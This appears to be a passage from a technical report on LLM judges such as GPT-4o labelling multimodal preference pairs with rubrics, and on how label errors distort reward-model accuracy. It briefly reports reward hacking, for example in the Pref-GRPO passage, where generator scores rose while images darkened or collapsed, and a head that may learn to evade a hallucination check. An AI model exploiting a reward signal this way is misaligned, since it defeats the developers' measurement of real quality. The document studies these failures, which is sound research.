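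Scores may also change when the same judge rates the same answer again, as GPT-4V's often did in Chen and colleagues' repeated runs. GPT-4o may be more consistent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a cheap way to check by resending a random tenth of the requests and comparing the results.

Taking the median of three runs, as Yu and colleagues do, reduces random errors. If a yes-or-no verdict is wrong with probability e, and the runs are independent, the median is wrong with probability

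3e² − 2e³

If errors are independent across runs, taking the majority vote of three runs reduces a 10% error rate to 2.8%. Voting doesn't remove errors that recur in every run. On VL-RewardBench, five votes would have raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 60.3% to about 69% if its errors were independent, but Li and colleagues measured only 62.4%. GPT-4o seems to repeat most of its mistakes there, so further runs would mainly add cost.

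### One impression across all criteria

A judge that likes an answer overall may mark it generously on every criterion, which psychologists call the halo effect. A polished description of the bicycle may earn full marks for "no invented detail" because it is clear and complete, even though the judge never checked the saddle. The weights then matter little, because every score reflects the same overall impression.

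Good answers are often good in several ways, so high correlations between scores don't prove a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) therefore measured the correlation that remained between scores for different traits of an essay after a statistical model had accounted for the essay's overall level. Across 12 language models, this correlation averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. It was between 0 and 0.07 for one group of trained human raters and reached 0.26 for another, so the average model resembled the group with the stronger halo effect.

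The standard remedy for the halo effect is to send each criterion in a separate request. Pan and colleagues tested this on GPT-4.1, a later model related to GPT-4o. Its balanced accuracy was 70.4% when it checked the whole list at once and 82.2% when it checked one criterion at a time, giving reasons in both cases. Some of this gain may come from overlooking fewer criteria rather than from a weaker halo effect. Separate requests also don't fully remove the effect, because the judge still reads the whole answer each time and can form the same impression.

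Adding criteria isn't a reliable fix either. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that every added dimension creates new ways for criteria to interfere with one another.

### When a fluent answer outweighs the picture

The most serious bias for image labels is perceptual. A judge may accept a false claim about the picture because the answer is well written and otherwise makes sense. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) separate two causes in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*. The judge may misread the picture, or it may read the picture correctly when asked directly but not use that information when judging the answer.

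To measure both, the researchers took correct answers and changed only a visual detail, such as a color, a number or the position of an object, keeping the reasoning and style the same. The judge passed if it preferred the original. If it failed, the researchers asked it a direct question about the picture. A wrong reply pointed to the first cause, and a right reply to the second.

| Judge | Misread the picture (%) | Read it correctly but misjudged (%) | All errors (%) |
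|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0 | 16.4 | 30.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B | 9.4 | 14.1 | 23.5 |
| Flex-Judge-VL-7B after further training | 6.7 | 7.6 | 14.3 |

Each untrained judge had answered the direct question correctly in more than half of the cases where it made an error. Better perception alone would therefore not fix many of the errors. The direct question is an imperfect test, since a judge can guess correctly or find one question easier than checking a whole answer, but the second cause is too common to dismiss.

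Park and colleagues also altered answers to include both a false visual detail and faulty reasoning. The untrained judges rejected these answers more than 80% of the time, but their accuracy fell by over 10 points when the visual detail was the only error. The faulty reasoning had let them reject an answer without using the picture.

None of these error rates is for GPT-4o. The closest figure is GPT-4o's 32.4% error rate on VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, which were deliberately hard. That test didn't separate misreading from failure to use what the model saw. GPT-4o probably makes both kinds of error, but their proportions are unknown.

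A criterion such as "no invented detail" prompts the judge to check the picture, but the judge may still accept the answer's description without checking. If GPT-4o overlooked 30% of invented details and made no other mistakes, 30% of the labels would be wrong in pairs like the bicycle one, where the truthful answer is less complete. All of these errors would favor the answer with the invented detail.

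It might help to have the judge describe the relevant part of the picture before it reads the answer. If the judge has already written that the saddle is empty, an answer that puts a cat there contradicts the written description. This could address the second cause but not the first. Judging by the table, it could remove at most 54% to 60% of the untrained judges' errors.

Written references work in a similar way. Yu and colleagues have several models draft each checklist and merge the results, so that one model's misreading is less likely to become the standard. A reference can state what is on the saddle, but it can't list everything that is absent from the photograph, so the rubric still needs a general criterion for invented details, and the judge still has to apply it.

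Park and colleagues retrained the judge. They showed it a correct answer, a version with a false visual detail and a version that also contained faulty reasoning, then rewarded it for ranking them in that order. This cut Flex-Judge's errors from 23.5% to 14.3%. The effect on judging in general is less clear. With equal amounts of data and the same kind of reward, training on ordinary preference pairs raised the correlation with human scores from 0.404 to 0.454, while training on the pairs with perceptual errors raised it to 0.458.

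The paper also reports a higher average correlation with human scores for the retrained judge (0.466) than for GPT-4o (0.439). These averages don't seem comparable. GPT-4o's results on the 14 datasets average 0.44, matching the reported figure, but the retrained judge's average 0.35. GPT-4o also agreed with people more often when choosing between two answers, with ties excluded (73.6% compared with 64.5%).

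### Changing the label by changing the weights

Even a judge with perfect perception can't settle which quality matters more. In the bicycle example, A wins 8 to 7 because "no invented detail" is worth 3 points and "complete" is worth 2. If the weights were swapped, B would win 8 to 7, even though the judge's verdict on every criterion would stay the same.

Both answers name the right object and are clear, so those points cancel:

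score of A − score of B = weight of "no invented detail" − weight of "complete"

The label therefore depends only on which of the two weights is larger, and equal weights produce a tie. Someone who can't see the photograph may care most about truthfulness, while someone searching an archive may prefer the fuller description despite the cat. Either label depends on a decision about what the answers are for, and calling it ground truth hides that decision.

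Developers can measure how much the labels depend on the criterion weights without running the judge again. If they have stored the verdict on each criterion, they can recalculate the totals with several reasonable sets of weights and see which labels change. Pairs that keep the same winner under every set are safer to use.

Weighted totals also let minor strengths make up for a major failure. An answer that calls the bicycle a motorcycle can still earn points for clarity. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues mark some criteria as essential. A chosen answer must get full credit on nearly all of them, with at most one half mark, and a rejected answer must fail one or get half marks on at least two. The totals must also differ by a minimum margin. When they dropped the essential-criteria requirement, the model trained on the resulting pairs scored 58.4% on their own benchmark instead of 61.0%.

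A judge that adds up the points itself can also override the rubric. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge recorded that one answer didn't provide it, but chose that answer anyway for its better explanation. Having a program calculate the total from the separate verdicts prevents this.

### Can a model write the rubric?

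Models write much weaker rubrics than experts do. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 40.2% to only 46.7% with its own rubric, but to 73.4% with the experts'. The gap between self-written and expert rubrics was 22 to 28 points for all seven judges compared, including much stronger ones. So the main problem was deciding what to check, although even the best judges stayed near 85% with expert rubrics.

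Five automatic methods recovered 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched none of the experts'. Zhang and colleagues call these unmatched criteria "hallucinated", which is too harsh, since a criterion can be sensible even if no expert listed it. The missing criteria are more worrying. For example, one prompt asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric gave credit for asking for the rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favored an answer that simply assumed 3%.

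GPT-4o-mini didn't judge more accurately when it generated more rubrics. Its accuracy was 48.0% with four of its own rubrics per prompt and 46.8% with 32. Using more of the experts' criteria raised its accuracy from 64.5% with two to 72.7% with eight.

Better instructions can improve model-written rubrics. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model writes criteria from five points of view, including those of a user, a subject expert and a teacher, and also sets the weights. This raised the accuracy of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on a text benchmark from 52.3% to 74.5%. The five viewpoints account for only part of that gain, since a single viewpoint reached 64.4% once the model could also see a sample answer while writing the rubric.

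In a separate training experiment, Fu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write the rubrics and GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. A small model trained on the five-viewpoint rubrics beat the best single-viewpoint version by 1.7 points on one test and 3.4 on another. This is modest evidence that GPT-4o writes more useful rubrics when prompted to consider several viewpoints, at least for text.

Higher accuracy doesn't guarantee a better rubric. Liu and Wang trained a rubric writer by rewarding it whenever its criteria led the judge to the known preference. Accuracy on preference pairs rose, but the rubrics moved further from those of experts. A developer who adjusts a rubric until it reproduces the known labels for a set of pairs may therefore end up with criteria that separate those pairs for the wrong reasons.

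## What do wrong labels do to a reward model's measured accuracy?

Wrong labels lower a reward model's measured accuracy if its mistakes are unrelated to the judge's. The gaps between models narrow, but the better model still scores higher. If a reward model makes the same mistakes as the judge, wrong labels raise its measured accuracy, and a worse model can outscore a better one. In the Omni-Preference audit, 83% of the labels matched the human majority, which gives a realistic error rate for the calculations.

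### When the errors are independent

Suppose each label is right with probability q and the reward model picks the better answer with probability a. A pair has only two answers, so the model matches the label when both are right or when both are wrong:

measured accuracy = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

With q = 0.83, a model that is right 90% of the time scores 76.4%, and one that is right 80% of the time scores 69.8%. A perfect model scores 83%, because it is marked wrong on every mislabelled pair. The table gives the results for other values of q, as percentages.

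| True accuracy | Measured, 95% of labels right | Measured, 83% right | Measured, 70% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95.0 | 83.0 | 70.0 |
| 90 | 86.0 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| 80 | 77.0 | 69.8 | 62.0 |
| 50 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

The measured accuracy gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by 2q − 1, which is 0.66 when 83% of labels are correct and 0.40 when 70% are. Smaller gaps are harder to tell from chance, so the number of pairs needed grows in proportion to 1/(2q − 1)². A benchmark with 1,000 pairs and 83% correct labels therefore separates two models about as well as 436 correctly labelled pairs would.

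The 83% is uncertain because people make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that error rates estimated from human labels measure how often a judge disagrees with the annotators, not how often it is wrong. If the human majority is right 95% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the judge's, 83% agreement means that about 87% of the judge's labels are right. If people and the judge tend to make the same mistakes, the share could be as low as 78%.

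### When some labels are worse than others

The formula preserves the order of the models only if each model is as accurate on the mislabelled pairs as on the rest. This condition can fail even when no model has copied another's mistakes. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that results become biased or unstable when a judge is more reliable on some parts of a test set than on others.

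Suppose half the pairs in a benchmark depend on a visual detail, and the judge labels 70% of these pairs and 96% of the others correctly. Overall, 83% of the labels are then correct. Suppose also that the errors are independent within each half.

| Model | Visual pairs: true accuracy (%) | Other pairs: true accuracy (%) | Overall: true accuracy (%) | Overall: measured accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
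| A | 95 | 75 | 85.0 | 70.5 |
| B | 70 | 95 | 82.5 | 74.7 |

Model A is more accurate overall, but B gets the higher measured score. A's 25-point lead on the visual pairs shrinks to 10 points, while B's 20-point lead on the others shrinks only to 18.4. In effect, the benchmark gives less weight to the pairs that the judge mislabels more often. If the judge overlooks invented details, those are the pairs where a reward model needs the image to choose correctly.

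### When the reward model shares the judge's mistakes

Wrong labels distort a reward model's measured accuracy more if the model errs on the same pairs as the judge. Suppose the judge mislabels 17 of 100 pairs. Model X errs on 15 pairs, all of them correctly labelled, and model Y errs on 20, including all 17 that the judge got wrong. Measured against the judge's labels, X is 68% accurate and Y is 97% accurate, although their true accuracies are 85% and 80%.

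| Model | Truly right | Matches among the 83 correct labels | Matches among the 17 wrong labels | Measured accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 85 | 68 | 0 | 68 |
| Y | 80 | 80 | 17 | 97 |

Y is five points less accurate than X, but its measured accuracy is 29 points higher. Y's measured accuracy of 97% is also well above the 83% that a perfect model would get, since only 83% of the labels are right. To match 97% of the labels, Y must have matched wrong ones on at least 14% of the examples.

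The general case depends on r, the share of mislabelled pairs on which the reward model picks the truly better answer:

measured accuracy = a + (1 − q)(1 − 2r)

On a mislabelled pair, the model's answer is marked wrong if it is right and right if it is wrong. If a model's true accuracy is 80% and 83% of the labels are correct, its measured accuracy can be anywhere from 63% to 97%, depending on how often it is right on the mislabelled pairs.

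| Accuracy on the mislabelled pairs (%) | Measured accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 |
| 80 (independent errors) | 69.8 |
| 50 | 80.0 |
| 20 | 90.2 |
| 0 | 97.0 |

A model can score above the ceiling without having learned its mistakes from the judge, because some pairs are hard to judge. For example, a model that is right on 90% of all pairs but only 60% of the mislabelled ones scores 86.6%, which is above the ceiling.

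Because r lies between 0 and 1, measured and true accuracy can differ by at most 1 − q, or 17 points here. This bound holds however the errors are related, but it is wide. A measured accuracy of 76.4% is compatible with any true accuracy from 59.4% to 93.4%. When comparing two models, the errors can push their scores in opposite directions, so only a measured lead of more than 34 points guarantees that the leader is better. The labels shift the gap between X and Y by the full 34 points, turning X's 5-point lead into a 29-point deficit.

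The same labels can also have different error rates for different reward models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge by its sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. If we treat the labels as a judge of each reward model's choices, their sensitivity is 80% for X and 100% for Y, while their specificity is 100% for X and only 15% for Y. A correction estimated from X would therefore be badly wrong for Y. This matters because, according to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), many pipelines built to measure one model's accuracy end up comparing two models.

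One-sided errors can be large in practice. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept a set of answers to questions about videos fixed and changed only the solved examples in the judge's prompt. When most examples showed the judge accepting an answer, it accepted far more answers than people did, and measured accuracy rose by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equal skew towards rejection left the judge close to the human consensus, so the two effects wouldn't cancel. General leniency can't inflate scores in the same way on preference pairs, because each pair always has one winner, but a judge's bias towards long or fluent answers raises the scores of every reward model that shares it.

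### Training and testing on the same judge

A reward model is most likely to share GPT-4o's mistakes if it was trained on GPT-4o's labels. Suppose GPT-4o often overlooks an invented detail in a fluent description, such as a cat on a bicycle saddle. The reward model then learns to prefer such descriptions, and if GPT-4o also labels the test, that preference raises its measured accuracy. GPT-4o's random mistakes don't have this effect because they contain no pattern for the reward model to learn.

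A reward model can score too high even if it copies fewer of the labeling mistakes than Y does. Suppose 12 of the 17 wrong labels follow a pattern and 5 are random slips. A model trained on GPT-4o's labels repeats 10 of the 12 patterned mistakes and errs on 10% of all other pairs. Its true accuracy is about 81%, but it scores 85% against the labels. A model trained on human preferences, whose errors are unrelated to the label errors, has a true accuracy of 86% but scores only 74%.

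A benchmark that uses GPT-4o's rubric scores as reference labels measures how closely a reward model agrees with GPT-4o. GPT-4o itself would score 100%, apart from variation between runs, so the benchmark can't identify a reward model that is better than GPT-4o.

Some reward models are more accurate than GPT-4o, at least on some tests. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) built one without human preference labels. They left Alibaba's Qwen3-VL unchanged and trained a small scoring layer on its internal representations. The largest version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's verdicts replaced the benchmark's labels, that version would score about 57% assuming the two models' errors were independent, and at most about 93% however their errors overlapped.

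The same paper shows how much a link between training and test data can raise a reward model's accuracy. Of VL-RewardBench's 1,247 pairs, 326 overlap with RLAIF-V, a training set labelled by AI models. Reward models trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on the overlapping pairs, while models that had never seen the data scored 60% to 64%. The RLAIF-V models had no advantage on the other 921 pairs. People had checked the benchmark's labels, so the gain probably came from familiarity with the pairs rather than from copied mistakes. Keeping training and test pairs separate would prevent this gain, but if GPT-4o labelled both sets, a reward model could still learn its scoring patterns from one and be marked correct for reproducing them on the other.

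Testing on human labels avoids the problem, as Kong and colleagues did with Omni-RRM.

### Random errors in training data

Reward models tolerate random errors in their training labels fairly well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with pairs of text answers that annotators had compared on a seven-step scale, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". The researchers replaced some of these labels with random ones, trained a reward model built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and tested it on two unaltered benchmarks.

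A random label often indicates the correct winner by chance. If the original label indicates a winner, a label drawn at random from the seven steps has a 3 in 7 chance of reversing it. The second column of the table gives the resulting share of reversed labels.

| Labels replaced (%) | Labels reversed, estimated (%) | RewardBench (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 84.3 | 65.4 |
| 25 | 11 | 80.4 | 65.5 |
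| 50 | 21 | 75.7 | 62.9 |
| 75 | 32 | 72.2 | 59.7 |
| 100 | 43 | 53.2 | 45.2 |

An error rate of 17% falls between the second and third rows, which suggests a loss of roughly 4 to 9 points on RewardBench and at most about 3 on RM-Bench. The RewardBench loss may be partly chance, because the score varied between 80.8% and 84.6% without a clear trend in another of the paper's noise tests. With half the labels replaced, accuracy fell more on RewardBench's hard chat pairs (from 72.8% to 63.6%) than on its ordinary ones (from 94.1% to 89.4%).

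The standard formula for training reward models explains this tolerance. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and a share e of the labels is reversed at random. The share of labels that favour A is then

½ + (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as fewer than half the labels are reversed, most labels still favour the response that most people prefer. If 90% of people prefer A and 17% of labels are reversed, 76.4% of the labels favour A. The reward model learns a lead of 1.2 points for A instead of 2.2, so it is less certain but still picks A. Random reversals would therefore reduce accuracy only slightly with enough data, but with limited data they make the pattern harder to learn, especially where people's preference is weak.

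Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, found a similar tolerance at a later stage, when a reward model guides the training of an image generator. The generator produced eight images for each prompt, and the reward model compared them in pairs. Each image's reward was the share of its comparisons that it won. In one run, the researchers reversed the result of each comparison with a probability of 10%.

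| Image generator | UniGenBench | T2I-CompBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 61.30 | 48.17 | 62.92 |
| After training, 10% of comparisons reversed | 67.92 | 51.03 | 70.12 |
| After training, no comparisons reversed | 69.46 | 51.85 | 70.53 |

The generator kept 78% to 95% of its improvement despite the reversed comparisons. Each image took part in seven comparisons, so one reversal had a limited effect on its reward. Reversals also shrink the differences between win rates, but the training method largely undoes this by rescaling the rewards within each group of images.

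### Consistent errors in training data

These experiments reveal little about a judge that keeps making the same mistake. Random reversals are harmless with enough data because correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every kind of pair. A consistent bias can make most labels wrong for one kind of pair while the overall error rate stays low. Suppose 10% of the pairs contain a fluent answer with an invented detail, and GPT-4o prefers that answer in 60% of them. If it errs on 12% of the remaining pairs, its overall error rate is about 17%. But most labels for the pairs with invented details would train the reward model to prefer the false answer, and more data would only make it more confident.

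Afsharrad and colleagues also ran a test that they call "systematic shift noise", and performance barely changed even when they altered every label. They moved each label one step up or down with equal probability, so the shifts had no overall direction, despite the test's name. A one-step shift can turn a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't reverse a preference. The result is good evidence that a reward model can perform well even when annotators misjudge how much better an answer is, but it isn't evidence about a judge that consistently picks the wrong answer.

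Tools that search for bad labels can miss consistent errors too. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab to flag suspicious labels in five text datasets. It flagged 6% of the labels in UltraFeedback, which come from a language model, but 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, which have human labels. Cleanlab looks for labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, so it is good at finding erratic labels. It will flag few labels from a judge that always prefers the longer answer, because that judge is easy to predict. The low figure for UltraFeedback therefore doesn't show that its labels are more accurate, but it fits Lambert's rule of thumb that model labels have little noise and a lot of bias.

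The paper's own remedy compares each label with those of similar answers, and training ignores the labels that don't fit. On text data with artificially reversed labels, this cut the reward model's mean squared error from 0.083 to 0.063 on one dataset and from 0.089 to 0.057 on another. But if GPT-4o overlooks invented details in many similar descriptions, the wrong labels agree with one another, so this remedy also misses them. Pan, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when errors resemble the systematic patterns of correct labels.

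*Pref-GRPO* shows how a consistent bias in a reward model can harm an image generator trained on its scores. When Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward as the reward model, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With HPSv2, the images became oversaturated and their quality collapsed after about 160 training steps. The generator's UniGenBench score ended at 58.77, lower than before training. Reversing 10% of comparisons at random had done far less harm.

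The images darkened partly because of bias in the reward models and partly because the training method magnified tiny differences between the scores of similar images. When the researchers turned UnifiedReward's scores into win rates, the images darkened much less, although the reward model was the same. The harm a biased reward model does therefore depends partly on how developers use its scores.

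### What correct labels would not reveal

Some differences between reward models stay hidden even when the labels are right. Li, Fan and colleagues showed this by training two heads on pairs of image captions. Each pair had a real caption and a version with a changed fact, such as a blue fence instead of a red one. They sorted the pairs by how strongly CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, reacted to the change. One head learned from the quarter with the strongest reactions and the other from the quarter with the weakest.

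The two heads scored about the same on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, at 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench's hallucination pairs, they scored 72.0% and 78.4%. The head that scored lower on hallucination scored higher on reasoning, with 63.4% against 56.8%. The hallucination gap is probably real, since it comes from 749 pairs, but the reasoning gap comes from only 317 and could be chance.

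Two reward models can have the same average accuracy but be right on different pairs. The average doesn't show this difference even when every label is correct, so wrong labels don't explain the tie. For someone who needs a reward model to catch invented details, its accuracy on pairs that test for them is more useful than the average.

Models can also be ranked by something irrelevant when their scores are averaged. On all the available pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, a 2-billion-parameter version of the reward model beat an 8-billion-parameter version by 70.8% to 65.9%. Most of its advantage came from the bias category, where it scored 99.8% and the larger version scored 18.7%. Li, Fan and colleagues attribute this to answer length, because the smaller version tended to give longer answers lower scores and the larger version tended to give them higher scores. On the five categories left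 after excluding bias and short visual questions, the larger version led by 65.8% to 60.2%.

Benchmark accuracy also did not predict how well a reward model picked the best of 16 answers from the same generator. On one set of difficult questions, the 2-billion version beat a majority vote by 10.8 points and the 8-billion version by 7.2, although the larger one scores slightly higher on VL-RewardBench (68.2% against 66.9%). The researchers then trained a head on the generator's own answers, which automatic checks had labeled right or wrong. It scored only 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, but when it chose the captions, the share that mentioned absent objects was 5.1 points lower than for the generator's default captions.

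The check for absent objects supplied training labels for the captions and also measured that last gain, so the head may have learned to avoid what the check detects without becoming more truthful in general. The check compares captions with a fixed list of object types, so it would miss a wrong colour or an invented action. Li, Fan and colleagues say that settling the question would take a separate measure of hallucination.

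## Would a newer judge or a panel of judges solve the problem?

A newer judge or a panel would solve only part of the problem. The best newer judges are clearly more accurate than GPT-4o on hard image pairs, but they still get about one pair in four wrong, and their developers can withdraw them, as OpenAI is withdrawing GPT-4o. A panel corrects the mistakes its members make separately but not the ones they share, and leading judges share many.

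### Where GPT-4o stands among judges

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat et al., 2025) tested judges on 4,000 pairs of answers, most from newer and stronger models than the first Multimodal RewardBench used. Three of the four tasks involve generated pictures: creating an image from text, editing an image, and producing a sequence of text and images, such as an illustrated guide. The fourth, multimodal reasoning, is the closest to rubric labels for answers about images. In that task, the judge sees a visual problem and two worked answers, some of which include sketches or cropped images.

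Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the human-based label, where guessing would give 50%.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Text and images in sequence | Multimodal reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.8 | 68.2 | 67.0 | 53.0 | 63.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (open) | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
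| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |

These scores are lower than the judges would get on ordinary pairs. For the three picture tasks, the researchers dropped every pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts from nine judges agreed. They also discarded pairs with conflicting or undecided human ratings, which helps explain why annotators agreed on 95.6% of the rest.

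The judges differ enough to matter for a benchmark. If label errors are independent of a reward model's errors, a true gap of 10 points between two reward models would appear as about 2 points with GPT-4o's labels on these pairs, and about 5 with Gemini 3 Pro's.

GPT-4o's reasoning result looks even worse when the pairs are split by what is wrong with the worse answer. In some pairs, that answer reaches the wrong solution, and in others, it reaches the right solution through flawed reasoning. Guessing would give 50% in every row.

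| Form of the two answers | Flaw in the worse answer | Pairs | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both text only | Reasoning | 112 | 55.8 | 75.9 | 75.5 |
| Both text only | Solution | 238 | 56.5 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Both with images | Reasoning | 115 | 50.4 | 69.6 | 71.9 |
| Both with images | Solution | 238 | 50.4 | 67.0 | 84.8 |
| Only the better one has images | Reasoning | 44 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 84.9 |
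| Only the better one has images | Solution | 100 | 80.0 | 88.0 | 87.0 |
| Only the worse one has images | Reasoning | 53 | 18.9 | 36.8 | 67.0 |
| Only the worse one has images | Solution | 100 | 18.0 | 40.0 | 72.0 |

When only one answer contained images, GPT-4o picked that answer about 81% of the time, whether or not it was better. Its high scores in two rows therefore reflect a preference for images rather than good judgment. GPT-5 has a weaker form of the same bias, and Gemini 3 Pro's is weaker still.

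Hu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is no longer suitable for evaluating frontier multimodal models, especially on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. That seems right for answers like these, since a judge that can't solve a visual puzzle has little basis for choosing between two stronger models' conflicting answers. This doesn't show that GPT-4o's labels are close to random on simpler requests, such as describing a photograph.

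Taking both answers from one model limits self-preference, but those answers tend to be closer in quality, so the judge makes more mistakes. On the benchmark's text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 79.7% of the time when two different models had made the images and 70.4% when the same model had made both.

Judges from 2026 have also improved on the older image benchmarks, but unevenly. In tests by Yu and colleagues, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT-5.4 both scored 82% on the first Multimodal RewardBench, where GPT-4o had scored 71.5%. On VL-RewardBench they scored 74% and 78% respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher still, but Yu and colleagues mark those results as possibly contaminated because the model may have seen the test pairs in training. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, which records human preferences, the three models scored only 67% to 71%, while GPT-4V scored 77.3% in 2024 with a different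 setup. Newer judges seem much better at finding definite errors but not obviously better at predicting what people like.

The evidence for audio is thinner. *Audio-Aware Large Language Models as Judges for Speaking Styles* (2025) compared models as judges of whether spoken replies followed instructions about voice style. The average correlation with human scores was 0.355 for GPT-4o's audio version and 0.640 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's correlation was only 0.319 when it judged speaking style in role-play.

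### Which versions of GPT-4o remain?

By mid-November 2026, the May 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o no longer appeared on OpenAI's list of upcoming shutdowns, but developers could still call the other two snapshots and GPT-4o mini. The table shows which versions some of the judge results depend on.

| Version | Known use as a judge | Shutdown date |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Li and colleagues' tests on VL-RewardBench | 14 January 2027 |
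| GPT-4o, November 2024 | Pan and colleagues' tests of single criteria | 14 January 2027 |
| GPT-4o mini, July 2024 | One of Omni-Preference's two judges | 14 January 2027 |
| gpt-4o-audio-preview, December 2024 | Manakul and colleagues' tests on speech | 23 July 2026 |

The audio versions are probably gone already. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page set the general name gpt-4o-audio-preview to shut down on 7 May 2026, and *Deprecation notice* gives the July date for the December 2024 snapshot. A later OpenAI list still shows "gpt-4o-audio" as available until January 2027, but in the forum thread *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist or you do not have access*, a user reports that OpenAI's interface returns no model by that name.

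Switching to a newer OpenAI judge does not protect against a shutdown. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 on 11 December 2026, a month before the remaining GPT-4o snapshots. It normally promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, but its notice for GPT-4o is dated 14 October 2026, only three months before the shutdown. Preview models can be shut down with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

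### What a benchmark loses with its judge

If the original judge is shut down, researchers can still use its stored labels to score new reward models. They can also audit the labels, because an audit needs only the prompts, the answers and the verdicts. But they can't test how the judge responds to reversed answers or a reworded criterion, or label new pairs by the same standard.

A silent update is harder to notice. Developers often call a model by a general name, which the provider can redirect to another snapshot. According to the same forum thread, gpt-4o-audio-preview last pointed to a snapshot from June 2025, although two older ones had existed. If a team used the general name over several months, its labels may come from different snapshots. The benchmark would then mix the biases of those snapshots, and nobody could separate them without a record of which snapshot produced each label.

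An open-weight judge avoids both problems, because researchers can download the model and keep it. In Hu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-VL-32B was on average five points more accurate than GPT-4o, but about eight points less accurate than GPT-5.

### Scores can shift when the judge changes

OpenAI recommends replacing GPT-4o with GPT-6 Luna. Neither Hu et al. nor Yu et al. tested it, so their results don't validate the switch. A study of a different family of judges suggests how the switch could go wrong.

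*A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) examines how Google's Gemini models score recordings of customer-support calls. "Full-duplex" means that the caller and the agent can talk at the same time. Three people and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 152 conversations and 57 clips with deliberately damaged sound. They rated each recording from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, such as pronunciation and audio clarity. The researchers then repeated the scoring with two newer Gemini models and left everything else unchanged.

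Rank correlations with people stayed about as close to the human level as before, but the scores themselves did not stay as close to people's scores. On average, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored audio clarity 1.52 points lower than people did and adaptation to the caller's pace 1.44 points lower. It came within one point of the average human score for audio clarity on 34.9% of recordings, compared with 89.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3.5 Flash, also a newer judge, came within one point of people on at least 60% of recordings for all eight qualities, compared with six for the original judge.

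The ranking ability that carried over to the newer models was rather weak. Gemini 2.5 Flash's correlations with people ranged from −0.01 to 0.25 across the eight qualities, and people's correlations with each other ranged only from 0.01 to 0.47. Most recordings got high marks, which left few differences to rank, so the study can't show whether the models would agree on which of two clearly different replies is better.

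A constant shift in scores cancels out when the same judge scores both answers, but not when a team extends an old benchmark and compares new scores with stored ones. Suppose the retired judge gave answer A a 3 and would have given a new answer B a 4. If its replacement scores everything 1.5 points lower, B gets a 2.5 and loses to A's stored 3. The new judge therefore has to score both answers. Fixed cut-offs, such as those Ding and colleagues used for video answers, also need to be reset.

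### What a panel can do

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

If three judges are each right on 80% of pairs and err independently, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err on the same pairs, the vote is right only 80% of the time. Polling one judge repeatedly is close to having judges that share the same errors. In Hu and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over nine verdicts improved GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two Gemini models by only about one point each.

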